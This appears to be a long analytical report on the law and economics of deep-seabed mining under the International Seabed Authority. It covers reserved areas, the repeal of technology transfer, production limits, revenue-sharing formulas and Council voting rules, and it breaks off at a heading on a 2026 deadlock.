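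The Metals Company's filings for American investors describe similar arrangements with both sponsors, which receive an annual administration fee and, once mining begins, a payment based on the quantity of nodules recovered. The sponsors have received nothing from the second payment so far because neither company has begun commercial mining.

The Convention allows a sponsored company to apply for a reserved area only if a developing state "effectively controls" the company. This could mean legal control, which a state has over a company that it registers, licenses and supervises. It could also mean economic control, which belongs to whoever owns the shares and appoints the directors. NORI and TOML meet the legal test but would have difficulty meeting the economic one. The Authority accepted their applications, but the meaning of the phrase was still in dispute in July 2019, when the African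 Group asked for a definition and Poland and South Korea called for legal clarity.

### Who benefits from the reserved areas

Supporters of sponsorship can point out that the Convention itself opened reserved areas to companies as well as to states and the Enterprise. Nauru and Tonga could not realistically have financed a mine, and waiting for the Enterprise would have brought them nothing. Sponsorship gives them fees, experience in regulating an industry and a claim to future payments. It has also given Nauru influence that its single Assembly vote could never have provided, most visibly in 2021, when Nauru used its position as a sponsor to press the Council for mining rules. A joint venture with the Enterprise would not have been very different in practice, since a foreign partner would still have supplied the money, the technology and probably most of the management.

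Critics object that reserved areas have become a cheap way for northern investors to obtain sites that other contractors had already surveyed. An investor needs a developing state as sponsor to enter a reserved area, but any of the Authority's roughly 120 developing members can fill that role, so each has little bargaining power. A small state that asks for a large share of the proceeds may lose the company to another sponsor. It must also supervise a company that may have more staff and resources than the state's regulator.

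The category of developing state is also broad. The state-owned company China Minmetals and a company sponsored by Singapore both hold contracts for reserved areas, although China has several other seabed contracts and has contributed reserved sites itself. The reserved-area contracts comply with the rules, but they do little for countries that lack money or technology.

The argument for sponsorship is a convincing defence of Nauru and Tonga's choice, given the alternatives, but a much weaker defence of the system, because of how the profits are distributed. Under the 1982 plan, any profit the Enterprise did not keep for its own operations would have gone to the Authority, to be shared among all members. When a sponsored company mines a reserved area, its shareholders receive the profit and one state receives the sponsorship payments. Other developing countries can expect only their share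 of whatever the Authority charges the contractor, which they would also receive from a mine outside the reserved areas.

The Enterprise has the first claim to each reserved area, but without money it has little reason to use that claim. On 8 September 2025 Impossible Metals Bahrain, an affiliate of a Californian company, applied to explore reserved areas in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. The International Seabed Authority reports that the Enterprise's interim Director-General told the Secretary-General the next day that he had no objection.

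## Compulsory technology transfer and its repeal

The 1982 Convention gave the Enterprise a claim on its competitors' technology as well as mine sites. Article 5 of Annex III required every contractor to promise to sell its mining equipment and know-how to the Enterprise if the Enterprise could not buy them elsewhere. The 1994 Agreement repealed this requirement before the Enterprise could use it.

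### What a contractor had to promise

A company had to agree to Article 5 to qualify for a contract. The article defined technology as the specialised equipment and know-how needed to "assemble, maintain and operate a viable system". The definition included manuals, designs, operating instructions, training and technical advice, along with the legal right to use them.

A transfer would have taken four steps.

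1. When it applied, the company described its equipment and methods to the Authority in general terms, leaving out trade secrets, and explained where such technology was available.
2. The Enterprise tried to buy the same technology, or something equally efficient, on the open market on "fair and reasonable commercial terms and conditions".
3. If the Enterprise found that it could not, the Authority could call on the contractor to supply its own technology on such terms, through a licence or a similar arrangement.
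4. If the two sides disagreed over whether an offer was fair, either could take it to binding arbitration. A contractor whose offer fell short had 45 days to improve it before the Authority could impose a fine or suspend or cancel the contract.

The Enterprise would therefore have decided for itself whether the market had failed it, but it could not have dictated the price.

Contractors would also have relied on technology owned by other firms. If that technology was not generally on sale, a contractor could use it in the Area only if the owner gave written assurance that it would also supply the Enterprise on fair commercial terms. A supplier with no dealings with the Authority would have had to accept the Enterprise as a customer or lose the contractor's seabed business.

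Developing states could claim the same promises, but *The Transfer of Technology under the Implementation Agreement* (Stoll, 1995) describes three limits. A state could use the technology only to mine the reserved site that the same contractor had given up, and could not let it pass to a third state. It also could not claim technology from a contractor that the Enterprise had already asked.

Contractors' promises to transfer technology were to apply until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. The Enterprise has never mined anything, so contractors would still be making these promises in 2026 if the article were still in force.

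Governments also had a duty to help the Enterprise get technology. If it still could not get what it needed to start mining and processing, the Council or the Assembly could convene the states that had access to the technology, and those states then had to take "all feasible measures" under their own laws to make it available. Garrison argues in *Lessons for a pandemic preparedness treaty from previous successes and failures* (2021) that these measures could have included compulsory licensing of patents. Another scholar he cites thought that tax breaks or other financial incentives might have been enough.

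### Equal participation or forced sale

Developing states wanted to take part in the mining as well as share the revenue. Their reasons were partly political, and Stoll suggests they may also have hoped that the skills would spread to other industries. Votes and reserved sites did not give them the technology to mine, and they expected the few companies and research institutes that had it to withhold it from a competitor.

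Developing states made similar demands elsewhere in the Convention. M. C. W. Pinto, a writer on the negotiations quoted by Stoll, observed that these states usually asked for technology where they controlled a resource and could offer something in exchange. For example, a coastal state may require foreign fleets to transfer fisheries technology in return for access to its waters. The Convention gave coastal states clear rights over those fish. But a company that believed it was already free to mine the seabed would see Article 5 as requiring it to give up its property for permission it did not need.

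Developing states had first asked for the technology free of charge, so agreeing to commercial terms was already a concession. Those terms could be quite favourable to the seller. Under an informal American paper of March 1979, which Garrison reproduces, the price could cover development costs, including those of failed projects, as well as the owner's risk and a reasonable profit. The Enterprise would have to keep the technology secret, use it only on the seabed and give the owner any improvements royalty-free.

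A contractor would have been well paid on those terms but could not have refused to sell. Garrison reports that the leading companies did not want to share technology so important to them, and that they appear to have had considerable political influence. Even a generous price might not have compensated a company for equipping a rival that would sell the same metals.

Governments also worried about military uses. UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. would be obligated to transfer technology under UNCLOS* presents the argument that acoustic systems, seabed data and undersea robots could help a buyer hunt submarines or hide its own missile submarines in deep water. Article 5 covered only technology that the contractor was "legally entitled to transfer", which arguably left room for export controls. But a contractor that could not obtain the owner's assurance for restricted equipment would have had to mine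 without it. Proponents of the security argument also feared that China or India could use seabed mining as a pretext for buying such equipment on the open market, a concern that extends well beyond Article 5.

### Section 5 of the 1994 Annex

Section 5 repealed Article 5 in a single sentence and set out new principles in its place.

| Subject | Article 5 (1982) | Section 5 (1994) |
|---|---|---|
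| First step | Purchase on the open market | Purchase on the open market, or a joint venture |
| If that fails | The Authority can require the contractor to supply its technology | The Authority may ask contractors and their sponsoring states to help |
| Terms | Fair and reasonable commercial terms | The same, with effective protection of intellectual property |
| Who can benefit | The Enterprise and, within narrow limits, developing states | The Enterprise and any developing state seeking the technology |
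| Outside suppliers | Written assurance, or the contractor cannot use the technology | No requirement |
| Enforcement | Arbitration, fines, suspension or loss of the contract | States undertake to cooperate and to ensure that their contractors do; no specific penalty |
| Time limit | Ten years after the Enterprise starts production | None |

Stoll traces the new procedure to the old duty on governments, which the negotiators extended to contractors but weakened. The 1982 Convention required states to "ensure" that the Enterprise got the technology, whereas the 1994 Agreement requires them to cooperate in "facilitating" its acquisition. Developing states gained a little, because they can now ask for help without applying for a reserved area and the procedure never expires. Article 144 of the Convention also still requires the Authority to acquire technology and to encourage its transfer to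 them.

Some American critics think Section 5 still goes too far. UNCLOS Debate's *Technology Transfer* includes the claim that a company with a breakthrough would have to sell it to rivals or risk having to give it away. Section 5 does not support this claim, since it provides for commercial terms and protects patents. The critics have a better case against the requirement that governments ensure their contractors "cooperate fully", because the Agreement does not define full cooperation.

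By 1994 the dispute had lost much of its urgency. Stoll cites specialists who believed that the relevant technology was available on the open market, and deep seabed mining had become less commercially attractive. If those specialists were right, the Enterprise would have had no grounds for invoking Article 5, and developing states lost little at the time from its repeal. They did lose a safeguard in case a company later developed something better and refused to sell it. The wider campaign for cheaper access to technology had also failed, and a new world trade agreement was strengthening intellectual property rights.

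### Training and scientific cooperation

Contractors still have to train people from developing countries at their own expense. In its 2013 guidance, the International Seabed Authority told applicants to settle a training programme before signing a contract and to give it the same priority as any other activity. Contractors must therefore still share knowledge to gain access to the seabed, though much less than Article 5 would have required.

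In the year to March 2026, 11 contractors provided 70 new training places, according to the International Seabed Authority's annual report (2026). The Authority's *Selection of candidates for training programmes under plans of work for exploration* (2026) covers the following round, in which 11 contractors offered 39 places. By 10 July the Legal and Technical Commission had filled 35 of them from 339 applications.

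| Training | Places | Length of each |
|---|---|---|
| Theory courses with two Russian contractors | 10 | 2 weeks |
| Practical training on board ship with Poland | 8 | 10 days |
| Engineering with two Chinese contractors | 6 | 1 month |
| Fellowships with Beijing Pioneer | 5 | 3 months |
| Training at sea with Tonga Offshore Mining | 2 | 6 weeks |
| Training on land with a Japanese contractor | 2 | 1 month |
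| Internships with a French and a Belgian contractor | 2 | 2 and 3 months |

Of the 35 trainees, 14 came from Africa, 15 from Asia and the Pacific, and six from Latin America and the Caribbean. More than half the training places last two weeks or less, and the 35 places add up to about three years of one person's time. Some contractors offer more, including places on master's courses. The International Seabed Authority (2025) reports that it has given certificates to 237 trainees from more than 45 developing states since 2022.

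The training draws almost ten applications for every place, but training was only one item in Article 5's definition of technology. A month of engineering instruction in China does not give a trainee's country designs, equipment or a licence to use them. Garrison quotes a 2021 study by Y. Ning, which found that the Authority had concentrated on training and ignored the transfer of technology, especially patented mining equipment. Ning recommended using the reserved areas as leverage to obtain that technology.

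The Authority's more recent work follows the same pattern. It runs joint training and research centres with Egypt and China, and helped complete an assessment of Tanzania's marine technology needs, which it presented in July 2025. Its annual report for 2026 records no request to contractors under Section 5. A research and training fund set up in 2022 had raised about $2.21 million by the time of that report.

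### The comparison with the Montreal Protocol

Garrison compared the seabed clause with the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out ozone-destroying chemicals, to find lessons for a pandemic treaty. The Protocol requires its parties to take "every practicable step" to ensure that the best available substitutes reach developing countries quickly, on "fair and most favourable conditions". In 1990 the parties agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs of switching, including patents and royalties. The fund began with $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and had $500 million for 2018 to 2020. Developing countries obtained new technology for uses such as refrigeration, foams, solvents and fire protection.

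Garrison describes Article 5 as a product of the New International Economic Order that did not survive the market philosophy of Reagan and Thatcher. He attributes the Protocol's success largely to its funding and to political leadership in the face of a severe common threat.

Ideology is the weaker part of this explanation, because industrial states' commitment to free markets did not stop them from financing a technology transfer they wanted. The Reagan administration opposed Article 5 but ended up supporting the Montreal Protocol, as Garrison himself notes. In 1990, when the seabed consultations opened, industrial states agreed to pay for technology transfer under the Protocol on terms that sound more generous than those of Article 5.

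Funding explains more, because most companies that would not give their technology away would accept payment for it, which the Multilateral Fund could provide. Yet the 1982 Convention had also promised the Enterprise money, and the industrial states rejected that too. Helping factories abroad to stop using the old chemicals protected the donors' own populations, because damage to the ozone layer affected everyone, whereas equipping the Enterprise would have given the industrial states a subsidised competitor.

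The ozone technologies were also easier to obtain than the seabed technology. The best ones usually had more than one supplier, some were too old to be under patent, and companies had developed many of them jointly for unrestricted use. In the early 1980s, a handful of consortia held the seabed technology, and they had tested only prototypes.

The Convention's general rules on marine technology, in Part XIV, ask states to cooperate and place no direct duty on companies, which Stoll suggests may be why they caused little dispute. Nobody repealed these rules, but Long (2022), in *Striking an Equitable Balance under the BBNJ Agreement*, finds fundamental weaknesses in them as well. Removing compulsion made technology transfer acceptable to industrial states but did not make it effective. Garrison acknowledges that transfer under treaties is usually disappointing, so the Montreal Protocol is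 an exception that needs explaining. His comparison has only two main cases, and they differ in too many ways to show how much each cause contributed.

Garrison calls the attempt to make transfer compulsory a failure, which is true of the negotiations. But Article 5 was never tested in practice, because its repeal took effect before anyone had begun to mine. Nobody knows whether arbitrators could have set a fair price for untested equipment, or whether the Enterprise could have operated what it bought. It is also unclear how many companies the clause would have driven away. Several pioneer investors registered sites while it was still in the text, so it did not deter everyone. However, the Enterprise did not yet exist to ask them for their technology, and they may have expected the clause to change before the Enterprise was created.

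## Production limits, compensation and revenue sharing

Most developing states never expected to mine the seabed. The 1982 Convention promised them a share of the revenue from seabed mining, and it promised those that exported the same metals from land some protection against the new competition. The 1994 Agreement kept the wording of the revenue-sharing promise but removed most of the protection.

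### The nickel ceiling

Article 151 limited how much metal contractors could take from nodules for up to 20 years after mining began. The negotiators set the limit in nickel, the metal that mattered most to the companies. A contractor with an approved plan of work still needed a production authorisation. The Authority had to grant the tonnage requested unless that amount plus earlier authorisations exceeded the "nickel production ceiling" for any year of planned production (IMOA, *Section 3. Development of Resources of the Area*).

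Ceiling = growth in world nickel consumption over the five years before mining began + 60 per cent of the growth since then

Suppose the world used 1 million tonnes of nickel in the year before those five years, and consumption then rose by 3 per cent a year. By the year before mining began, it would have grown by 159,000 tonnes. Seabed miners could have produced about 180,000 tonnes of nickel in their first year and 270,000 in their fifth, of which the Enterprise had first claim to 38,000. Mines on land would have kept their existing market and 40 per cent of growth after mining began. The Authority would have calculated growth from a trend line through the latest 15 years of consumption. If the trend rose by less than 3 per cent a year, the Authority would have used 3 per cent, but the ceiling could never exceed the total growth in the actual trend.

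This arrangement suited nickel exporters, including Canada, better than it suited Zaire or Zambia. The ceiling limited the other metals only indirectly, to the amounts found in the same nodules as the authorised nickel. Mero's figures had shown that nodules hold a lot of cobalt relative to the size of its market. Seabed miners could therefore have driven down the price of cobalt without exceeding the ceiling.

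Article 151(10) required the Assembly to set up a system of compensation or other assistance for losses that the ceiling did not prevent. The system would cover developing countries whose export earnings or economies suffered seriously because seabed mining had reduced the price of a mineral or the amount they could sell. The Convention did not set an amount, and it left the Economic Planning Commission to recommend where the money would come from.

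### Market rules and an assistance fund

Section 6 of the 1994 Annex abolished the production ceiling by cancelling paragraphs 1 to 7 and 9 of Article 151. Contractors must now follow sound commercial principles, and world trade rules limit the subsidies they may receive. Governments may not discriminate between metals from the seabed and metals from land. A state that suspects a breach of these trade rules can start dispute proceedings. This gives land-based producers a remedy against subsidized seabed mines, but not against mines that simply have lower costs.

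Section 7 replaced the compensation system with an economic assistance fund. The International Seabed Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and other Economic Benefits from Deep-Seabed Mining* (Technical Study 31, 2021) describes the fund's limits. The Council decides the size of the fund on the Finance Committee's recommendation. The fund can draw only on voluntary contributions and payments by contractors, including the Enterprise, and only after the Authority has covered its administrative expenses.

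The 1982 text also ranked compensation behind administrative expenses, so this change was smaller than the loss of the ceiling. But developing producers lost the chance to seek other funding, which they would need most in the early years. Prices can fall as soon as buyers expect new supply, while the fund will have no mining revenue until contractors' payments exceed the Authority's costs. A claimant must also show how much of its loss seabed mining caused, which will be difficult in markets where prices move for many other reasons.

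### What contractors owe

Annex III of the Convention (United Nations, 1982) set detailed rates for contractors' payments. Section 8 of the annex to the 1994 Agreement replaced those rates with principles.

| Payment | 1982 Convention | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Application fee | $500,000 | $250,000 for each phase, exploration or mining |
| Annual fee | $1 million from the start of the contract | An amount set by the Council, due only once commercial production begins |
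| Charge on production alone | 5 per cent of the metals' value for ten years, then 12 per cent | No fixed rate; payments must be within the range for similar mining on land |
| Charge combined with a profit share | 2 per cent, later 4 per cent, plus 35 to 70 per cent of net proceeds from mining | A possible system, with no fixed rates |

The Council has not adopted a rate under the new principles. *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area* (Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet, 2026) uses a financial model that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed for the Authority. In the model, contractors pay a royalty of 2 per cent of the metals' value for five years and 6 per cent after that.

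A mine that produced $2 billion of metal a year for 25 years would pay $2.6 billion at those rates, compared with $4.6 billion under the 1982 production charge. The 1982 charge might not have raised more money, however, because it might have stopped companies from building the mine.

RNRF's *A Comprehensive Approach to the Payment Mechanism for Deep Seabed Mining* objects that the Council's talks on payments have prioritized enabling mining over fair compensation for the lost resources. Section 8 partly explains this because it requires the Council to keep charges close to those for mining on land, though it does not require the Council to choose the low end of the range.

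### Who can block the sharing rules

Article 140(2) requires the International Seabed Authority to provide for the "equitable sharing of financial and other economic benefits" from the Area without discrimination. The Authority acknowledges that the Convention's negotiators agreed on this principle but gave little attention to how it would work. Even the list of beneficiaries is uncertain. Article 140 mentions peoples who have not gained independence, but only parties to the Convention can be members of the Authority, and the Authority's study found no practical way to ensure that money reached such peoples.

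The Finance Committee drafts the sharing rules, the Council recommends them and the Assembly approves them. Any single member of the Committee or the Council can hold up a draft, and the Assembly cannot write its own. The treaties set no deadline or default formula. If the members never agree, contractors will still have to pay, but developing states will have no way to claim a share.

Before sharing revenue, the Authority must cover its administrative expenses, which were about $10 million in 2021, and the Council must then set aside money for the assistance fund. Technical Study 31 also raises the possibility of repaying the $144 million that members contributed to the Authority's budget between 1998 and 2020. Otherwise, it argues, states that joined after mining began would benefit from an institution that others had paid for. But rich countries would receive most of the refund, because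 they pay most of the contributions under the UN's scale. Neither treaty requires this repayment, and it would delay payments to developing states.

### One formula applied to Ghana and Niue

Technical Study 31, written mainly by the economist Dale Squires and Michael Lodge, then the Authority's Secretary-General, compares three formulas. The simplest starts with an equal share for every person, then adjusts it for income.

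Weight = average income per head of the member states ÷ the state's own income per head

Share = (the state's fraction of the members' population × its weight) ÷ the sum of the same product for all members

Income here means gross national income, everything a country's residents and businesses earn. The average for 2015 to 2017 was $14,359 per person. The calculation for Ghana, a poor country of about 28 million people, has three steps.

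1. Ghana's income was $1,488 a head, so its weight is 14,359 ÷ 1,488, or 9.65.
2. Ghana had 0.4365 per cent of the members' population. Multiplying 0.004365 by 9.65 gives 0.0421.
3. The same product for all 167 members adds up to 6.362. Dividing 0.0421 by 6.362 gives Ghana 0.66 per cent of the money.

Niue, a Pacific island state with about 1,600 people, had an income slightly above the average, which gives it a weight of 0.96. It had 0.0000251 per cent of the population, so its share is 0.00000377 per cent. If the Authority had $100 million to distribute, Ghana would receive $662,000 and Niue $3.77.

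The study tests two ways of correcting such extremes. One sets a minimum share of about 0.001 per cent and a maximum of 16.31 per cent. The other, labelled the geometric mean in the study, takes the square root of each state's product before calculating the shares, which narrows the gap between large and small states.

| State | Simplest formula, from $100 million | Geometric mean, from $100 million |
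|---|---|---|
| India | $30.8 million | $7.8 million |
| Ghana | $662,000 | about $1.14 million |
| Niue | $3.77 | $2,720 |

The paper favours the geometric mean because it distributes the money most equally among states. On the Gini scale, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means that one state receives everything, it scores 0.63, compared with 0.87 for the simplest formula. But this measure counts each state once, whatever its population. Under the geometric mean, Niue would receive about $1.70 per person and Ghana about four cents, although Niue's income per head is roughly ten times Ghana's. Equality among states is therefore a questionable test of fairness for a resource that the Convention vests in "mankind as a whole".

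A stronger adjustment for income does not solve the problem either. Squaring the weights makes more states lose than gain, and a few gain a great deal.

### Estimated payments per country

In April 2025 Squires proposed a revised formula, in a report to the Finance Committee, that also took account of how vulnerable each state was. In February 2026 the international lawyer Harvey Mpoto Bombaka and the economist Ben Tippet used this formula to estimate what each member would receive. Greenpeace, which commissioned their work, wants a moratorium on seabed mining.

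The scenario has six nodule mines in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, three opening in 2028 and three in 2031. The contractors pay the royalties in the MIT model. The Authority spends $13 million a year on administration and sets aside a quarter of its revenue for land-based producers, and members share the rest. All figures are yearly averages in 2018 dollars, each worth about $1.28 in 2025.

| | 2028–2030 | 2031–2035 | 2036–2056 |
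|---|---|---|---|
| Value of metals sold | $5.55 billion | $12.6 billion | $16.05 billion |
| Royalties paid to the Authority | $111 million | $504 million | $963 million |
| Left for members to share | $70 million | $365 million | $709 million |
| Average African state | $344,000 | $1.78 million | $3.45 million |
| Average Pacific island state | $46,000 | $241,000 | $468,000 |
| Brazil | $2.3 million | $12.2 million | $23.6 million |

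The first payments to Zambia would equal about 0.001 per cent of its economy. The Marshall Islands, which earns about $31 million a year from selling access to its tuna, would receive $11,000 a year at first. Nauru, which has sponsored a contractor since 2011, would receive $20,000, rising to $203,000. The revised formula would also give South Africa slightly more than the Democratic Republic of Congo, which is much poorer and has more people.

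Greenpeace's position is a reason to check the assumptions, but several of them probably make the estimated payments too high. Mining is very unlikely to start in 2028, as the calculation assumes, because the Council has not adopted the rules for it. The calculation also deducts nothing for the Enterprise or for repaying members' contributions. However, Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet leave out a proposed "equalisation measure", which could change how much contractors pay the Authority, though they do not expect it to alter the scale of the results.

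The study is less convincing when it contrasts these payments with the 94 to 98 per cent of revenue that would go to the companies, because that money has to pay for ships, equipment and processing. The study acknowledges that it cannot reliably estimate the companies' profit.

Even with five times as many mines and the same metal prices, the average African state would receive only about $17 million a year after 2036, because a 6 per cent royalty would be divided among some 170 states. In its own study, the Authority likewise expected the first payments to be too small for major projects in individual countries.

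### The Common Heritage Fund

One response to small payments is to pool them. A 1971 UN report suggested spending the first proceeds on priority programmes, because dividing them among all governments would leave each with very little. Technical Study 31 revived the idea as a Seabed Sustainability Fund. In 2024 the Finance Committee considered draft rules for what had become the Common Heritage Fund, and in 2025 it recommended making the fund a principal means of sharing benefits.

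The fund would pay for research, training and other projects that help states take part in governing the seabed. A management board and a scientific committee would oversee the projects. Under the draft rules, the fund would receive only what remained after the Authority had paid for its administration, the Enterprise and economic assistance.

The International Seabed Authority gives two further arguments for funding projects instead of giving governments cash. Governments might not spend the money to benefit their people, and a state deciding alone has little reason to pay for things that benefit everyone, such as knowledge of the deep sea. The Authority concedes that choosing and supervising projects would be expensive.

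Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet object that the fund would require states with a claim to the revenue to apply for grants instead. Countries with laboratories, data and experienced proposal writers would be best placed to win grants, and those countries are unlikely to be the poorest. Some projects, such as surveys and environmental monitoring, would also help the mining companies, so money meant for developing states could indirectly subsidize the industry. The draft rules do not guarantee any state a minimum payment or set a date for direct payments to begin.

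Article 140 does not rule out such a fund, since it covers "other economic benefits" and allows "any appropriate mechanism". Pooling makes sense for Niue, whose $3.77 share is too small to be useful. It is harder to justify for Nigeria, which would receive about $19 million a year after 2036 in the six-mine scenario and could run its own programmes. The fund could meet much of this objection by pooling money while revenue is small and switching to direct payments above a fixed level, but the draft contains no such rule.

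### Whether sharing rules must come before mining

Some opponents of early mining argue that the Authority cannot lawfully approve a mine until it has rules for sharing the revenue. They reason that if the Council approved one without such rules, it would be allowing mining without securing the benefit to mankind that Article 140 requires. The African Group has pressed for more time to discuss benefit-sharing.

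Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet are more cautious. They accept that the Convention prescribes no particular sum or form of sharing, but argue that the Authority cannot show that it is complying unless there is a guaranteed minimum payment and clear rules on when payments begin. They consider a moratorium the legally prudent course.

The treaty text gives strong grounds for approving a plan of work before sharing rules are adopted. The duty to share benefits in Article 140 depends on the detailed rules of Part XI, which do not make sharing rules a condition for approval. Article 162 deals with sharing rules and mining rules in separate clauses, and it gives priority to the rules for mining nodules. Revenue would also arrive only some years after approval, leaving time to agree on a sharing formula.

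The reply is stronger as a legal argument than as bargaining advice for developing states. Any developing state on the Council can block the mining regulations until it is satisfied with the sharing rules. Once the Council has adopted the regulations and approved mines, developing states lose most of that leverage, but any other member can still block a sharing formula.

### What the Authority has distributed

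The Authority has had no mining revenue to distribute, and its members have so far only paid money into it. Commercial recovery had not begun when the International Seabed Authority (2022) reviewed the question, and in 2026 contractors were still only exploring. Land-based producers have therefore had no losses from seabed mining to claim for, and the assistance fund has had no royalties to pay them with. The Authority counts scientific knowledge, training and environmental protection among the benefits it already provides, but it has no way to put a total value on them.

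## How the Authority has decided on mining since 1994

At the end of January 2026 the Authority had 31 exploration contracts in force, and it has never authorised a mine. The Council rarely, if ever, votes formally on mining, so this record depends more on what happens when members fail to agree. If the Legal and Technical Commission supports a plan of work, the plan is approved unless the Council rejects it. Mining regulations, however, need the acceptance of every Council member.

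### The approval rule in paragraph 11

Paragraph 11 of Section 3 of the 1994 Annex requires the Council to approve any plan of work that the Commission recommends, unless the Council votes to reject it. Rejection needs two-thirds of the members voting, including a majority of those voting in each of the four chambers. If R members vote to reject and K vote against rejection, and r and k are the same counts within one chamber, the Council rejects the plan only if:

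R ≥ 2K, and r > k in every chamber

Suppose 34 members vote to reject a plan and two investors vote against rejection. Rejection has 94 per cent of the vote but no majority in the investors' chamber, which has split two to two, so the Council approves the plan. Wolfrum pointed out in 1995 that two consumers or two investors could save a plan this way. If two of the four investors abstained and a third voted to reject, the fourth could save the plan alone.

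Three members of a four-member chamber must vote against an ordinary decision of substance to block it. Only two are needed to save a plan of work from rejection, because a majority of each chamber must support the rejection. Under paragraph 11, the applicant's sponsoring state can also vote. All four investors on the 2026 Council (France, Germany, India and South Korea) hold or sponsor exploration contracts, so any two of them could protect each other's applications.

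The 24 developing states on that Council could not reject a plan even if they all voted together. If all 36 members voted, they would also need two of Italy, Japan and Russia; two of France, Germany and South Korea; and either Australia or Canada, for a total of 29 votes.

Once the Commission has reported on a plan, the Council normally has 60 days to decide, according to the text reproduced by ChanRobles Virtual Law Library. If the Council neither decides nor extends the period, the plan counts as approved, so delay does not help opponents. If the Council rejects the plan, the applicant can challenge the decision through the Convention's dispute procedures.

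The Commission's recommendation determines whether a plan's supporters or its opponents need the votes. If the Commission advises against a plan or makes no recommendation, the Council can still approve it, but only under the ordinary rule for questions of substance, so three investors could stop it. The Commission had 41 members in July 2026 and decides by simple majority when it cannot reach consensus. If all of them voted, 21 experts could therefore secure approval for a plan that 34 of the Council's 36 states opposed. Wolfrum explains that the experts may consider only the applicant's qualifications and its compliance with the rules, which is meant to exclude political and economic objections, such as a country's fear for its copper exports.

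### Rejection under the 1982 rule

Rejecting a plan was usually even harder under the original Convention. Under Article 162(2)(j), a plan that the Commission had recommended counted as approved unless a Council member objected in writing within 14 days and alleged a specific breach of the requirements (United Nations, 1982). An objection led to conciliation. If the member still maintained its objection, the Council could reject the plan only by consensus among its members, excluding any states that had made or sponsored the application.

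The following table assumes that every member takes part and that the states opposing rejection have no link to the applicant, except in the first row.

| Members opposing rejection | 1982 rule | 1994 rule |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsoring state alone | Rejected | Rejected |
| One other state | Approved | Rejected |
| Two investors | Approved | Approved |
| Two members of the developing chamber | Approved | Rejected |
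| Ten of the 20 members of the developing chamber | Approved | Approved |

Under the 1982 rule, any Council member, however small its economy, could block the rejection of another state's plan. The 1994 Agreement transferred this power to pairs of states in the small chambers. It made rejection harder in one situation, because two investors that jointly sponsor an applicant can now block the rejection of its plan with their own votes, which would not have counted under the 1982 rule.

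Under the 1982 system, a contractor with an approved plan also needed a production authorisation, which enforced the nickel ceiling. If applicants' combined requests exceeded the ceiling, the Council chose among them by a three-fourths majority. Wolfrum cites the Uruguayan jurist Felipe Paolillo's view that developing states accepted near-automatic approval of plans only because this second permission remained. The 1994 Agreement abolished production authorisations but kept near-automatic approval, so developing states lost the condition on which they had accepted such approval. The loss was limited because the Authority could not have refused an authorisation while there was room under the ceiling.

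### Who holds the exploration contracts

The International Seabed Authority's *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026) lists 31 contracts held by 21 contractors: 19 for nodules, eight for sulphides and four for cobalt-rich crusts. The contracts are grouped below by the state that holds or sponsors them.

| State | Contracts |
|---|---|
| China | 5 |
| India, Russia, South Korea | 3 each |
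| France, Germany, Japan, United Kingdom | 2 each |
| Belgium, Poland | 1 each |
| Cook Islands, Jamaica, Kiribati, Nauru, Singapore, Tonga | 1 each |
| Bulgaria, Cuba, Czechia, Poland, Russia and Slovakia, jointly | 1 |

Developing states hold or sponsor 14 of the 31 contracts, not counting Cuba's part in the joint contract, but China and India account for eight of the 14. The other six are all in reserved areas. No African state holds or sponsors a contract, although Africa has more Council seats than any other region.

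A contract is also of little use to a state whose contractor has no technical partner. Kiribati's contractor, Marawa Research and Exploration, lost its partner, a company in the DeepGreen group, in March 2025. In April, Marawa asked the Authority to suspend its obligations until it found another, and in December it was still looking.

The Council is not known to have rejected a plan of work, but the Authority's status reports list only contracts in force, so they would not show a refusal. An application can stall before it reaches the Council, because the Council's 60-day period for deciding begins only when the Commission submits its recommendation. Impossible Metals Bahrain applied in September 2025, and its application was still pending when JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* reviewed the Council's March session. In July, observers were urging the Authority to reject it, according to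 the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 July 2026* (2026). They have a much better chance of stopping it in the Commission than in the Council.

Extensions are nearly as automatic. An exploration contract lasts 15 years, after which the contractor must apply to mine or obtain an extension of up to five years. According to the United Nations text of the 1994 Agreement, extensions "shall be approved" if the contractor has tried in good faith to follow its plan but, for reasons beyond its control, could not finish preparing to mine, or if economic conditions do not justify mining. In March 2026 the Council granted a third extension to six contractors that had signed in 2001, the International Seabed Authority reports, so they can explore for 30 years without mining. It granted three more extensions in July, including NORI's. The African Group said that extensions should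 not be automatic, but the treaty gives the Council little room to refuse one.

### Nauru and the two-year rule

Regulations for commercial mining need consensus in the Council, so a single member could hold up the industry indefinitely by objecting. Paragraph 15 of Section 1 of the 1994 Annex is meant to prevent this. A state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can ask the Council to finish the regulations, and the Council then has two years to do so. If it misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "none the less consider and provisionally approve" the applicant's plan of work.

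Nauru, a small developing state, made this request in June 2021 on behalf of NORI, using a clause that protected miners against obstruction. The African Group, the largest regional group of developing states, objected that the request would weaken the common heritage regime.

The deadline passed in July 2023 without regulations, and members disagree about whether the Council can now refuse a qualified mining application. On one reading, it must approve the application, using the general provisions of the Convention and the Agreement in place of regulations. On the other, it may refuse, because the word "consider" would otherwise have no purpose. The second reading makes better sense of the word, but it may not help opponents much. If paragraph 11 applies and the Commission has recommended the plan, they would still need two-thirds of the Council and a majority in every chamber to refuse it.

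NORI did not apply to the Authority for a mining contract when the deadline passed and still had not by July 2026, so the rule has never been tested. Wolfrum concluded in 1995 that the rule ultimately prevents anyone from using the consensus requirement to block seabed mining. He may be right about the law, but the rule has not given companies much confidence. The Commission's chair, Sissel Eriksen, told the Council in July 2026 that many contractors were spending far less than they had planned and attributed this to the lack of mining regulations.

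The Council had already missed its own target of 2020 when Nauru, one of the smallest member states, made its request. Without a vote, the request put a legal deadline on an open-ended negotiation, but Nauru could not make the 36 Council members agree on a text. When that deadline passed as well, members set a new, non-binding target of 2025.

### The deadlock in July 2026

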